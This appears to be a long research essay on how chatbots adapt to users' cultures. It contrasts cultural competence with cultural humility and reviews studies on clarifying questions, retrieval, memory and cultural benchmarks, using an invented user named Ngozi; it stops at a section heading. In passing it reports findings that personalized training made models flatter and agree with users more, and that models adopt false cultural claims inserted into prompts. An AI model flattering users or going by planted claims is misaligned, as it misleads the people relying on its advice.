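Marketing research suggests why people may resent adaptation even when a system identifies their group correctly. In *Calculators for Women*, Kim, Barasz and colleagues (2023) studied labels that aim a product at a particular identity. Women avoided products whose labels evoked a stereotype about women, and members of racial minorities reacted the same way to stereotypes about their groups.

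Kim and colleagues attribute much of this reaction to categorization threat, the feeling that someone has put you in a category against your will and reduced you to it. The effect was weaker when a product appealed to several identities at once or when people saw a good reason for targeting a group. Kim's business school, UVA Darden, therefore advises companies to base an identity appeal on a specific, practical need.

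According to *Escaping the crosshairs* (2014), people are less likely to buy a product when a message defines how they should express an identity than when it merely refers to that identity. To give an invented example, "Real runners wear these shoes" would put off more runners than "Shoes for runners". The researchers attribute this to the first kind of message leaving people less free to decide what their identity means to them.

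A chatbot could make the same mistake by telling Ngozi, "As a Nigerian, you'll want jollof rice." She would have less reason to feel reduced to her nationality if it listed jollof rice among several suggestions, or explained that it chose the dish because she had asked for one from home. This is an inference from shopping, where product labels are visible. A chatbot often adapts without mentioning it, so users may never notice that it has categorized them. They then wouldn't resent it, but they also couldn't correct a wrong guess.

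### Five conditions that may matter

These studies differ in five ways that may help explain why some people benefited from adaptation and others disliked it. The table compares them, and its last row shows whether researchers tested the effect of each condition.

| Study | Did people ask for adaptation? | Was the cue accurate? | What changed? | Did group members take part in adapting? | What could an error cost? |
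|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted therapy (Arundell and colleagues) | Usually unclear | Yes, for a broad group | Content, therapist and service | In some trials | Less effective treatment |
| AI and psychologist (Demetry and colleagues) | No | Yes, for language | Language and content | A Syrian-born psychologist wrote one version | Little for the raters |
| Writing suggestions (Agarwal and colleagues) | No adaptation at first | No cue at first | Default content and style | No | Less distinctive writing |
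| Dialect imitation (Basoah and colleagues) | No | Yes, self-reported | Style only | Several researchers used the dialect or slang | Little, in a video quiz |
| Identity labels (Kim and colleagues) | No | Yes | Label | Unclear | A lost sale |
| **Tested?** | No, inferred | No, inferred | Only by comparing trials | Only by comparing trials | No, inferred |

Whether the user asked for the adaptation probably matters, but none of these experiments compared requested with unrequested adaptation. The closest evidence is Kim and colleagues' finding that people object less to targeting when they see a reason for it. A user gives such a reason by asking for Nigerian recipes, but not by merely signing a message "Ngozi".

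The effect of misjudging a user's culture also has to be inferred, because the researchers recruited people who belonged to the groups. Their results are therefore close to the best case. A commercial system that guesses from names or topics would also harm people by misidentifying them. But identifying users correctly isn't enough, because Black participants who used African American English still preferred a chatbot that didn't imitate it.

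The results for therapy and dialect don't establish that adapting content helps and adapting style doesn't, because the studies also differed in almost every other respect. *Promising Directions*, a review of support for people with advanced cancer, compared programmes that changed only surface features with programmes that also addressed deeper values and beliefs. The deeper changes were associated with better results only for quality of life, and even that finding came from comparing separate trials.

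Some people who build AI systems support involving members of the group. Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*, studied eight systems already in use, including a health service with about 350,000 users in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria. They conclude that people such as field workers and local experts mattered more to safe and effective results than technical expertise alone. But they interviewed 17 developers and experts who had worked on the systems and no users, and they did not compare the systems with any built without local participation.

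How much harm an error does depends on the task and on where the user lives. For *Formative Evaluation of the Acceptance of HIV Prevention Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (2022), Peng, Wickersham and colleagues held focus groups with 31 men who have sex with men in Malaysia, where both secular and Islamic law criminalize sex between men. After watching a short introductory video, the men discussed a possible chatbot for HIV testing and prevention. They worried about privacy, stigma and inaccurate information, and anonymity was among the features that would make them more willing to use it. A chatbot that saved notes about its users, as ChatGPT does, could therefore deter these men or endanger them even if every note were correct.

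## Cultural humility as a different design stance

In most of the studies of adapted text, someone other than the user decided what the user's culture called for. Medical educators have debated an alternative since the 1990s called cultural humility, which holds that providers, such as doctors, should question their own assumptions and learn from the person what matters to them. It contrasts with cultural competence, the view that providers should know a culture's norms and apply them. Either stance can guide the design of a chatbot, and the choice noticeably changes its answers.

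### From Los Angeles to the medical school

Cultural competence came before cultural humility. According to *Training in Cultural Competence for Mental Health Care*, it emerged in the United States in the 1980s, as people recognized that health services suited diverse patients poorly. Minority groups had more unmet mental health needs and used services less. *The CARE (Curiosity, Attentiveness, Respect and Responsiveness, and Embodiment) Model* adds that courses often treated the problem as a lack of knowledge among clinicians and tried to solve it by teaching them about other cultural groups.

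Ungvarsky (2024), in *Cultural humility*, traces the newer idea to the case of Rodney King, a Black man whom Los Angeles police officers were filmed beating in 1991. Riots followed when the officers were acquitted of criminal charges. Melanie Tervalon, a paediatrician, developed the idea after her team ran several training sessions to ease racial tension among the staff of a children's hospital in California.

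In *Cultural Humility Versus Cultural Competence*, Tervalon and Murray-García (1998) object to treating competence as a finite body of facts that a trainee can master and be tested on. They describe a Latina patient who was moaning a few hours after surgery. A Latino doctor said she seemed to be in a lot of pain, but her nurse dismissed this because a nursing-school course had taught her that Hispanic patients exaggerate their pain. The course had made the nurse worse at her job, since she used a belief about a group to discount evidence of her patient's pain.

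The two paediatricians didn't reject cultural knowledge. They also mention coining, a Southeast Asian healing practice that leaves lines on the skin. A doctor who has never heard of it may mistake the marks on a Cambodian child for signs of abuse.

Their statistical evidence came partly from an American emergency department, where Latino patients with broken long bones were half as likely as white patients to receive pain relief. In a follow-up study, doctors there judged the two groups' pain to be about the same. Since the doctors weren't misreading the pain, a course on how Latino patients express it probably wouldn't have helped. This supports the claim that knowledge isn't enough, but it doesn't show that more self-examination would have changed what the doctors prescribed.

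### What humility asks of clinicians and institutions

Tervalon and Murray-García ask clinicians to keep examining their own biases and to give patients more control over the conversation. In one study they cite, doctors asked more than 90 percent of the questions. They want the doctor to become "the student of the patient". Their example is a Mexican American man who is also a father, a husband, a Catholic, a mechanic and a night-school student in East Los Angeles. Only he can explain which of these roles matter to his illness, and his culture may have little to do with his illness at all.

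Cultural humility applies just as much to institutions as to individual doctors. Under this approach, a medical school should look at who is on its faculty, whether senior staff take the same training as students, and what history it has with the surrounding community. If it teaches that doctors shouldn't use patients' children as interpreters, the hospital has to provide an alternative.

These demands are easy to overlook when cultural humility is applied to AI. *Addressing culture within healthcare settings* lists institutional accountability as one of the three dimensions of humility, alongside self-reflection and challenging imbalances of power. A chatbot that asks polite questions meets only a small part of these demands. A language model has no career over which to reflect on its biases, so the rest is the responsibility of the company, which decides whom to hire and how to respond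 when a community complains about a product.

### The case for competence

Defenders of competence can cite *Training in Cultural Competence for Mental Health Care*, which argues that people may avoid care, or not benefit from it, if they find that a provider doesn't understand their values. A well-meaning clinician who knows nothing about a patient's background can also miss things that no amount of openness will reveal, as the coining example shows.

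The nurse would also fail by the standards of cultural competence. Newer definitions of competence cover attitudes and behaviour as well as knowledge, so critics who object to memorizing facts are partly criticizing an older version. Tervalon and Murray-García nearly concede this when they redefine competence as a lifelong process before suggesting that "humility" might be a better name for it.

A weakness of cultural humility is its vagueness. *When in Rome…*, a study of healthcare for older South Asian adults in Ontario, lists as one of its strengths that providers don't need expert knowledge of each patient's culture. But the study also reports that several scholars find the concept unclear and lacking a concrete definition.

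There is little direct evidence on whether humility improves patients' health. The 1998 article is a guest editorial that argues persuasively for humility but reports no trial. The concept's vagueness makes trials harder, since two courses with the same name may teach different things. Supporters of cultural competence can cite trials of culturally adapted therapy, but those trials tested changes to the treatment rather than the clinician's stance.

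### One request, two systems

Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025) state the competence ideal for AI in *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning*. They want models to recognize culture-specific knowledge and norms, and to adjust their output to the expectations of individual users. Adjusting to individuals resembles humility, but a system that has only a group label has to take those expectations from the group.

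Suppose the Ngozi who lives in Leeds writes to a chatbot, "I've just found out I have depression. My parents grew up in Nigeria. How do I tell them?" The table shows how two invented systems might respond.

| | Adapting system | Humble system |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes | Her parents see depression as weakness or a spiritual problem | Her parents' background may matter, and she knows better than the system how |
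| Asks | Nothing | What she thinks they will say first |
| States | A plan: describe exhaustion before using the word "depression", and bring a pastor or an older relative | Depression is a treatable illness, she can choose how much to share, and here is a possible opening sentence |
| Leaves open | Very little | Which words to use, and whether to involve religion or relatives |

The adapting system gives Ngozi a plan she can use straight away if her father does think depression is a lack of faith. But if her mother is a psychiatric nurse, following the plan would mean hiding the diagnosis from the person best able to understand it. The plan also implies that her parents are probably prejudiced, which Ngozi may find insulting.

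The humble system avoids that mistake, but if she doesn't reply, she gets only fairly general advice. How much she gains depends on the question. If the chatbot asked "What does your culture believe about mental health?", it would be asking her to speak for Nigeria. A better question is "What do you think they'll say first?", because it suits a user from any background and the answer changes the advice. If she replies that her father will phone their pastor before she has finished speaking, the chatbot can discuss the pastor because she mentioned him, and can help her decide whether she wants the call and how to ask her father to wait.

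Neither system should hold back safety information while it works out the family's culture. If Ngozi mentions thoughts of suicide, the chatbot should respond to them before discussing her parents.

### An octopus that meets a new culture

Several proposals move AI towards the humble column of the table. Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025), in *Meta-Cultural Competence*, explain theirs with a thought experiment. A hyperintelligent octopus taps a telegraph cable that pairs of friends use to send messages between two islands. It learns from patterns alone how each pair writes, then cuts the cable and answers in the friends' place. This works until a shipwreck brings a new pair with a different shared background.

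The octopus could refuse to serve the newcomers or carry on with its old patterns, but either would be unfair to them. It could also stop to learn at fixed intervals, which Saha and colleagues compare to training models on one cultural dataset after another. But any combination of region, age, job or hobby can form a culture, so the datasets will always leave someone out. Saha and colleagues prefer an octopus that notices when a conversation doesn't fit, keeps the conversation going and learns the new pattern quickly.

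The octopus story is an awkward fit because the octopus is trying not to get caught, whereas a humble system should disclose the gaps in its knowledge. The proposal does require such disclosure, and it defines two abilities a system needs. Variational awareness means recognizing that the answer to a question differs between cultures. Explication and negotiation means telling the user what the system has understood and where its knowledge may be lacking, then learning the rest from as little input as possible.

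The researchers demonstrated a way to measure the awareness:

Variational awareness = average over countries of (uncertainty with no country named − uncertainty with the country named)

Uncertainty here is the Shannon entropy of the model's possible answers. About two-thirds of countries drive on the right, so the question "Which side do people drive on?" should leave an uncertainty of about 0.92 bits. Adding "in Kenya" should reduce it to zero.

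Saha and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B on 25 questions about everyday customs in five countries. Naming the country reduced the model's uncertainty for only 24 percent of the questions about Iran and 48 percent of those about India and the United States. On average, uncertainty rose slightly for every country except the United States. This is a small test of a small model, and they present it as an illustration.

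The measure also rewards a model for becoming more certain once it has a country. That is appropriate for traffic rules, but a model that became certain about how parents react to depression after reading "Nigeria" would be stereotyping. The test covers only awareness, not the ability to explain a gap and ask about it, which is closer to humility.

### Answers that depend on the conversation

Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, borrow from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who contrasted a twitch with a wink. The eyelid moves the same way in both, but only the wink means something, and an observer needs context to tell them apart. A description that includes this meaning is "thick", and Orlowski and colleagues want AI systems to produce "thick outputs".

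They set three conditions. The model must represent a specific cultural context, limited to what the product is for. It must be able to express layers of meaning such as formality and respect. And it must base its answer on the context and intent of the user's prompt. If Ngozi writes that she doesn't want to "disgrace" her parents, a thick answer would deal with what that word means in her family rather than list facts about Nigeria.

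The third condition implies that no model is culturally aligned in general, since the same answer can suit one conversation and fail in another. This argument is not backed by an experiment, and it gives little guidance for prompts with almost no context. The first condition still gives cultural knowledge a large role.

Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025), in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, propose a two-way process. Developers would find out which values matter to people in a particular use, such as therapy or teaching, and then let users shape the interaction through which the system aligns with those values. To support this proposal, the researchers had GPT-4o answer 72 two-option survey questions as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India. The model picked an option directly, reasoned before picking, or wrote something longer, such as an editorial.

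Similarity to the human answers depended on the format. For India, it was 0.58 for direct choices, 0.63 with reasoning and 0.62 for longer texts, where 1 is a perfect match. These differences are modest, with overlapping confidence intervals, and the scores for longer texts exclude the 29 to 40 percent that took no clear position. More importantly, the researchers chose all the formats and no users took part. The study adds to the evidence that survey results depend on how researchers ask, but it doesn't test whether users can steer a model towards their own values.

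### Can a model learn to ask?

Chatbots rarely ask questions on their own initiative. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognize ambiguous questions but seldom ask users what they mean. In *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025) tried to train models to ask more questions. They first compared questions that people in 18 countries had posted on Yahoo! Answers with questions that models wrote in the role of people from those countries. The models' questions varied less between countries than people's did, and their style was closest to that of people in Western countries.

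They then trained Llama 3 8B on questions from Brazilian, British and Filipino forums, and gave it 70 statements that invite a follow-up, such as one about a guest who walks straight into someone's kitchen. The instructions told the model to be curious but didn't tell it to ask questions. The best version, which added a small trainable component and left the original model intact, asked a question 75 percent of the time. A version with all its parameters retrained asked one 20 percent of the time, and the original model never did.

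A model can ask questions frequently without asking good ones. The best version responded to a statement about the social rituals of Brazilian football by asking what some popular traditions in Brazilian football were. The question is relevant, but the user would have to teach the model, and the answer wouldn't help it solve any problem the user has.

Borah and colleagues also tested whether questions improve a model's answers on three cultural benchmarks:

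| Method | NormAd (social acceptability) | CulturalBench (cultural knowledge) | Cultural Commonsense (customs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 70.5% | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Ask and answer sub-questions first | 72.1% | 67.6% | 49.6% |
| Same, with the trained model asking | 71.1% | 68.2% | 56.2% |

Most of the gains are small, and the model generated the answers to its own questions. The results suggest that breaking a problem into parts helps a model use the knowledge it already has, but they don't show what happens when a user answers the questions. In a sense, the method is the reverse of cultural humility, because a model that generates both a question about how Nigerian parents regard depression and its answer will draw on the same knowledge about the group as before.

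### When a question is worth asking

Questions take up the user's time, and a person who wants help telling her parents about depression may have little patience for an interview. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, offer a rule for deciding. In simplified form, a system should ask only if:

Expected value of its answer after the user replies − cost of asking and replying > expected value of answering now

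Suppose the chatbot has one plan for supportive parents and another for parents who will object. The right plan is worth 10 points to Ngozi and the wrong one 4. If the chatbot estimates a 70 percent chance that her parents will be supportive, answering without asking her is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4, or 8.2 points. A reliable reply from her would raise this to 10, so the question is worth asking if the burden on her is less than 1.8 points. If the estimate is 95 percent, a reply adds only 0.3 points. If one plan suits both kinds of parents, a reply adds nothing, whatever the estimate.

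In a test on household tasks, a system that used this approach satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions. It asked roughly a fifth as many questions and also did better than a system that always asked. In a separate question-answering test, when users could easily correct a wrong answer, the system often inferred that it should answer first.

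Language models played the users in these tests, so nobody got tired or took offence. Correcting a chatbot that has just implied your parents are superstitious is more of a burden than correcting one that has put the plates in the wrong cupboard, and a designer would have to account for that.

The rule could also increase the burden on minorities. A system trained mostly on Western text will be less certain about Ngozi's family than about an English one, so it will ask her more questions. Each question may be justified, but over a year she would spend much more time explaining herself than her neighbours. Designers can improve the system's knowledge so that it needs to ask less. They can also favour questions about the situation that they would put to anyone, let users skip questions and still get a useful answer, and check whether some groups are asked more than others.

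### The default culture while the system waits

Until the user says more, a system that sets group knowledge aside falls back on its default culture. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Culture Within*, using 9,261 everyday scenarios based on descriptions of norms in 75 countries. Three open-weight models gave advice with and without being told the country's name, and two other models judged whether the advice matched the documented norm.

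When no country was named, the match was 22 to 26 percentage points better for Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States than for the other countries. Naming the country cut this gap to between 7 and 9 points. Naming the United States changed the models' internal states least, which suggests that it was already their default.

This is strong evidence against designing a system to ignore cultural cues in the name of humility. University recommendations made without cues weren't neutral either. The humble system's advice to Ngozi also has a default, since "you can choose how much to share" treats the diagnosis as her private business. Some families see an illness as the whole family's concern, and she may too.

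A culturally humble system can still use what the user has said. Saha and colleagues treat culture as a reasonable starting guess when a system knows nothing else about a user, to be replaced as the user reveals more. The chatbot could tell Ngozi that its advice assumes she wants to speak to her parents alone, and add a sentence on what to do if an aunt or uncle would normally be present. She could then correct or ignore the assumption without first having to answer a question.

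### How questions and hedges can hide ignorance

People may also take a chatbot's question as proof that it understands. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used a chatbot for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or a flat. Half of them answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation. Everyone received three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement of the task.

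| Measure | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Participants who had answered questions felt that the chatbot understood them better and were more satisfied. They were also more likely to miss a fault if it was in a part of the answer that a question had touched on. They accepted 60 percent of such answers, compared with 43 percent when the fault was elsewhere. For example, the chatbot might ask whether they wanted to install a smart lock themselves, follow that preference, and then recommend a lock that would arrive a week too late.

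The experiment didn't involve culture, and because the researchers fixed the number of faults, it can't show whether asking questions reduces mistakes overall. But it does point to a danger. A chatbot could ask Ngozi about her father and then describe a stereotypical Nigerian father, and she may be more inclined to believe the description because the chatbot asked.

Polite language can have a similar effect. *OpenBloom* (2026) warns that fluent answers can mask cultural incompetence, and cites a reproductive health chatbot in urban India. Despite extensive work on its prompts, the chatbot gave individualistic advice about contraception and ignored the family's part in the decision. A hedge such as "every family is different" wouldn't have fixed that, because it is true of all families and so doesn't show what the system knows.

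A better hedge is to say specifically what the chatbot doesn't know. Tervalon and Murray-García want clinicians to admit when they don't know something and then seek help. A chatbot could write that it has no information on how Ngozi's parents talk about illness, and point her to a counselling service with Nigerian staff if it can find one. This approach is still limited because a model's account of its own assumptions is often unreliable.

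### Whose word to take

Cultural humility means believing what people say about their own lives, but models tend to adopt whatever claims the prompt contains. Arif and colleagues added false norms to their scenarios, such as a claim that people in Indonesia open presents as soon as they receive them. The share of answers that matched the documented norm fell from 58–75 percent to 16–43 percent. When the prompt attributed the false norm to a guide to local customs, no model exceeded 8 percent. Blocking the false statement inside the model restored the right answer in most cases, so the models usually had it available.

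Training on examples of false norms raised the share to between 85 and 93 percent. But it also made the models less likely to follow a genuine request from a person in the scenario. The researchers warn that such a model could dismiss someone who describes a real custom of their own community.

If the chatbot reads on a web page that Nigerians never discuss mental illness, it should check the claim against other evidence. But if Ngozi writes that her parents never discuss mental illness, she is the best available source, whatever most Nigerians do. She has less authority when she generalizes about 200 million Nigerians, even though she is one of them.

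### Knowledge for better questions

Cultural humility and cultural competence conflict less than the word "versus" in the 1998 title suggests. *Cultural Humility Training in Mental Health Service Provision*, a literature review, describes humility as part of the foundation of competence. Humility also depends on competence, because asking useful questions requires knowledge. A doctor who has heard of coining can ask the Cambodian family about it. A chatbot with no information about the role of churches in many Nigerian families is unlikely to ask Ngozi whether her parents would turn to a pastor. A chatbot that combines the two stances uses group knowledge to help choose its questions and a provisional answer, then bases its advice on what Ngozi says.

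The system also has to be able to use Ngozi's reply, because asking what her family expects wastes her time if it then gives her the default advice. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) tested models on health questions from simulated users who followed some norms of their culture and avoided others. Even when GPT-5.2 received a list of these preferences, it accommodated users' preferences on only 22 percent of the norms they wanted to follow, compared with 51 percent of those they wanted to avoid. With no information about the user, it had scored 47 percent on the norms to avoid, so much of that success probably came from never mentioning them. GPT-5.2 also marked the answers, and it agreed with human annotators less than two-thirds of the time.

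Cultural humility still conflicts to some extent with relying on knowledge about groups when a system can't ask people about themselves. An image generator has to draw a particular living room, and a person who translates a leaflet with AI may not know the readers. In these cases, knowledge about the group is the best guide available, and designers who aim for humility can do little more than make the result easy to change.

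No trial has directly compared the two stances in a chatbot. Researchers have tested questions with shoppers, simulated users and models that answered their own questions. Nobody has given people like Ngozi either an adapting system or a humble one and then found out how the conversation with their parents went.

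## Building and testing systems that adapt to the person

To adapt to Ngozi as a person, a chatbot needs accurate knowledge about cultures and a record of what she has told it. It also has to give her words more weight than its knowledge about her culture. Developers have tools for providing the knowledge and the record, but most tests can't show whether a system gives a person's words more weight.

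### Looking up cultural facts

Retrieval can supply cultural information that a model lacks. A program searches a collection of documents for text related to the user's request and adds what it finds to the prompt. Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) tested two versions in *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*. One searched a knowledge base they compiled from four cultural datasets, and the other searched the web. They tried the knowledge base with three small models but web search only with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

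Gemini scored highest on two tests of cultural knowledge when it could search the web. One test covered everyday life in ten countries, and the other asked whether behaviour in short stories was acceptable. Web search raised Gemini's accuracy on everyday questions about Ethiopia from 60.3 to 74.2 percent. For example, Gemini had chosen Real Madrid as the country's most popular sports team without web search, but with it correctly chose "coffee", meaning the Ethiopian Coffee Sport Club.

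The knowledge base helped less consistently. It lacked many facts, and about a quarter of the entries in one of its sources were about the United States. Its search also tended to return text about the right country but the wrong situation.

A third test measured stereotyping. In a typical question, the user says they know someone who is "a fighter" and asks which of four nationalities the person has. The only correct answer is a question mark, which means the model is unsure. Gemini did best without retrieval and chose the stereotyped nationality considerably more often with web search. The researchers suggest that text from the web can make a stereotype look like a fact.

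Nine people from each of the ten countries then rated how culturally informed the stories set in their own country were. Neither kind of retrieval made a clear difference to the ratings. Web search sometimes led Gemini to summarize a story instead of telling one, which lowered its ratings, so better-integrated search might score higher. But retrieval can only supply facts about a group, not details about one person's life, such as what Ngozi's family likes to eat.

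Developers can also build cultural knowledge into the model itself. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CALM*, train a model to represent texts from the same culture as more alike and texts from different cultures as less alike. They report better benchmark results than earlier methods. But this training resembles flattening differences within groups and exaggerating differences between them, so developers who use it should check whether the model's answers also become more uniform within each group.

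The main example in *CALM* has a similar weakness. A chatbot recommends beef to a user from Varanasi, a Hindu holy city, and the user is uncomfortable. Avoiding beef would be a sensible guess, but many Muslims live in Varanasi too. Asking about dietary restrictions would suit a user from any city.

### What to remember about a user

A system with memory can store group labels, such as "Nigerian", or things the user has said, such as "my father has diabetes". Many designs store both. *PersonaVLM* (2026), a design for a personal assistant that handles text and images, has a "core memory" that the model receives at every turn of a conversation. This memory must include the user's name and can include age and gender. A separate memory holds records of past conversations. Storing the name is useful for greeting the user, but it also puts a cultural cue in every prompt.

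Zhong and colleagues recommend storing a user's interaction history instead of demographic labels. Their dialogue experiment only partly supports this, because conversations moved answers away from the group average without reliably making them more accurate. They also warn that a long history can turn back into a label if the system keeps summarizing it. After a year, notes about a cousin's wedding in Lagos, a visa question and a recipe for egusi soup might shrink to "User is Nigerian".

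In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the two kinds of memory on real users. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. Some participants talked to a model whose prompt gave their demographic details, such as age, gender and employment status. For others, the prompt also contained a summary of their earlier conversations and preferences. The average rating was 52 out of 100 with demographic details alone and 59 with the summary added.

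This weakly favours storing what people have said. Kirk and her co-authors describe the differences between the prompts as minimal. Taken together, the models with personal information in the prompt scored 3.6 points lower than a generic model without it, largely because their answers were shorter. Training a model on each person's own ratings worked better, but the result scored only 1.5 points higher than a model trained on everyone's ratings combined. Both kinds of training made the models more inclined to flatter users and agree with them.

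Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed ratings by 1,396 people from the original study. Participants who had asked for shorter answers gave less credit for length when they rated later answers. Their general priorities, such as factuality or creativity, didn't predict this. A specific request may therefore be more useful to store than a broad self-description.

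Personal information still added little overall, improving predictions of which answer a person would choose by at most 0.13 percentage points. A better model of what people like in general improved them by 1.11 points. Most participants had only about six conversations, and few of their requests can have depended on personal details as much as a request for a dinner menu does.

Accurate notes about a user can also influence unrelated answers. *PersistBench* (2026) tests for this "cross-domain leakage" and for memories that make a model too agreeable. It notes that many systems insert a user's whole memory into every prompt. *PACIFIC* (2026) reports that irrelevant preferences can distract a model from relevant ones.

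Stored profiles can change how a model interprets feelings. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, gave 15 models the same emotional situations with different user profiles. Several of the best models interpreted them more accurately when the profile described a socially advantaged person. A system should therefore use only the stored notes that are relevant to the request. The father's diabetes is relevant to a Sunday menu but not to Ngozi's CV.

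### Letting users see and correct a guess

People prefer telling a system about themselves to having it infer things about them. Participants in the study by Kirk and colleagues rated the acceptability of methods that rely on what users deliberately provide, such as stated preferences and ratings, at an average of 74.2 out of 100. Methods that infer things from demographics, chat history or psychological traits averaged 52.5. Stated preferences are also fairly stable. When participants saw what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, 92 percent agreed that it still applied, although nearly half edited it when given the chance.

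A chatbot can also show users what it has inferred about them. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes TalkTuner, a prototype with a panel beside the conversation. The panel lists the chatbot's current guesses about traits such as the user's gender, with a confidence level for each. Users can correct a guess, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer.

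To find out how people react to the conclusions AI systems draw about them, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a tool that draws conclusions about users from their ChatGPT histories and links each one to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular users reviewed 215 conclusions about themselves and were generally more curious than distressed. Most still found at least one that made them uncomfortable, either because it misrepresented them or because they didn't want the system to know or use it. Participants were much less comfortable with advertisers using the conclusions than with the chatbot's provider doing so.

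A panel might show Ngozi the guess "Possibly Nigerian, based on your signature". She could correct it, delete it or allow it only for recipes. Monteiro and colleagues distinguish memory, which holds facts the user has stated, from inference, which goes beyond them. Deleting the inference about Ngozi might not be enough, because the chatbot can make it again if it still has her name.

A panel can also give a false sense of control. The tool produced its own plausible conclusions, which may not have been the ones that influenced ChatGPT's answers.

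Another option is to stop the cue from reaching the system. Dash and colleagues trained models to reword users' questions, and more than 94 percent of the reworded versions no longer linked the user to sensitive information. Rewording would protect someone who wants to stay anonymous, but it could remove details that Ngozi wants the chatbot to use.

### Users who follow some norms and reject others

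Many cultural tests treat a user as either belonging to a culture or not. CCBench, the health benchmark by Varadarajan and colleagues, simulates people who follow some of their culture's norms and reject others. It covers six cultures (Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese), with ten simulated users for each. Each user asks 52 questions from real health forums, for a total of 3,120 cases.

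The researchers took the norms from health profiles compiled by culture experts and linked each norm to one or more values. For example, they linked the norm that Afghan patients may hesitate to ask questions to respect for authority and to politeness. Each simulated user accepts some values (+1) and rejects others (−1) at random. The average decides how the user treats the norm:

Norm score = sum of the user's scores for the linked values ÷ number of linked values

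A positive score means the user follows the norm, and a negative score means the user avoids it. A user who accepts one of the two Afghan values and rejects the other scores zero, and the benchmark then ignores the norm.

Before answering, a model could read 18 earlier conversations in which the user revealed these preferences without naming a culture. The follow rate is how often the answer accommodated a norm the user follows, and the avoid rate is how often it respected the user's rejection of a norm. The table shows three of the five models.

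| What the model received | GPT-5.2: follow / avoid | Gemini 2.5 Pro: follow / avoid | DeepSeek-R1: follow / avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the health question | 3.5% / 47.3% | 2.1% / 38.2% | 2.3% / 38.2% |
| Earlier conversations | 6.5% / 51.7% | 4.9% / 45.3% | 4.4% / 46.0% |
| Conversations and an instruction to reason about culture | 10.3% / 52.5% | 10.5% / 46.9% | 5.1% / 46.4% |
| A list of the user's norms | 22.2% / 50.9% | 26.7% / 39.4% | 23.7% / 27.7% |

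The high avoid rates probably reflect default answers that rarely mention these norms. GPT-5.2's avoid rate was 44 points higher than its follow rate with no information about the user, and providing the conversations barely changed that gap. For example, an answer about a medical decision that never mentions older relatives passes if the user doesn't want them involved but fails if the user does.

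Listing the user's norms raised the follow rate for all three models, but it lowered DeepSeek's avoid rate to well below its rate with no information. Mentioning a norm may make a model more likely to apply it, even if it is listed as one the user rejects. A developer whose system stores notes such as "doesn't defer to elders" should test for this.

The instruction to reason asked models to identify cultural information in the conversations and work out how to tailor the advice. It mainly helped with norms that users follow. Varadarajan and her co-authors combine the two rates in a score that stays low if either rate is low:

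Combined score = 2 × follow rate × avoid rate ÷ (follow rate + avoid rate)

Given only the conversations, GPT-5.2 scored 11.5 percent, although the ordinary average of its two rates is 29 percent. Reasoning raised its score to 17.2 percent. The other models gained between 1 and 8 points, except for Qwen 3.5, which often produced long reasoning but no answer.

GPT-5.2 wrote the conversations and the marking criteria, and it also marked the answers, including its own. Assigning values at random may also have created combinations that few real people hold. Accommodating a norm isn't always good for the user. For example, one norm in the benchmark is reluctance to discuss reproductive health, which a chatbot could respect either by raising contraception tactfully or by leaving it out.

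### AI judges that miss the context

Researchers often use one AI model to mark another's answers because human marking is slow and expensive. *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) compared AI marking with the judgments of 60 people, five from each of 12 countries. Each person read 31 short scenes and rated whether the AI in each scene showed a given fault, such as stereotyping, fully, partly or not at all.

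One scene involved *usog*, a Filipino folk belief that a stranger's greeting can make a child ill. The AI named medical causes but also agreed to record the stranger's visit alongside the child's symptoms. People had to decide whether this encouraged a delusion.

The most common verdict was the same in all 12 countries for only one of 11 questions. Pakistani, Filipino and Nigerian participants, for example, were stricter than the rest about stereotyping. But Claude had written the scenes to suit each country, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between the scenes. Each country also had only five participants, too few to represent it.

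Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers' chosen judge, matched the majority verdict 67.7 percent of the time. The AI judges' verdicts varied less between countries than people's did, which Ayad and her co-authors attribute to a "modal" perspective that ignores culture. The judges agreed with people most in countries where people agreed with one another, such as Nigeria. Some of the judges' apparent errors therefore reflect disagreement among people, since any verdict will contradict someone if three Egyptians see a stereotype and two don't.

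The researchers then tested 13 models in conversations with and without a specific country as the setting. GPT-4o's score for implicit stereotyping averaged 2.9 out of 10 when the conversation had no cultural setting and 5.5 across the 12 countries. A developer who tested only conversations without a country would have underestimated the problem. However, each score without a country came from only nine conversations, and Gemini 3 Flash assigned all the scores, although its ratings had limited agreement with people's.

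### Who speaks for a community

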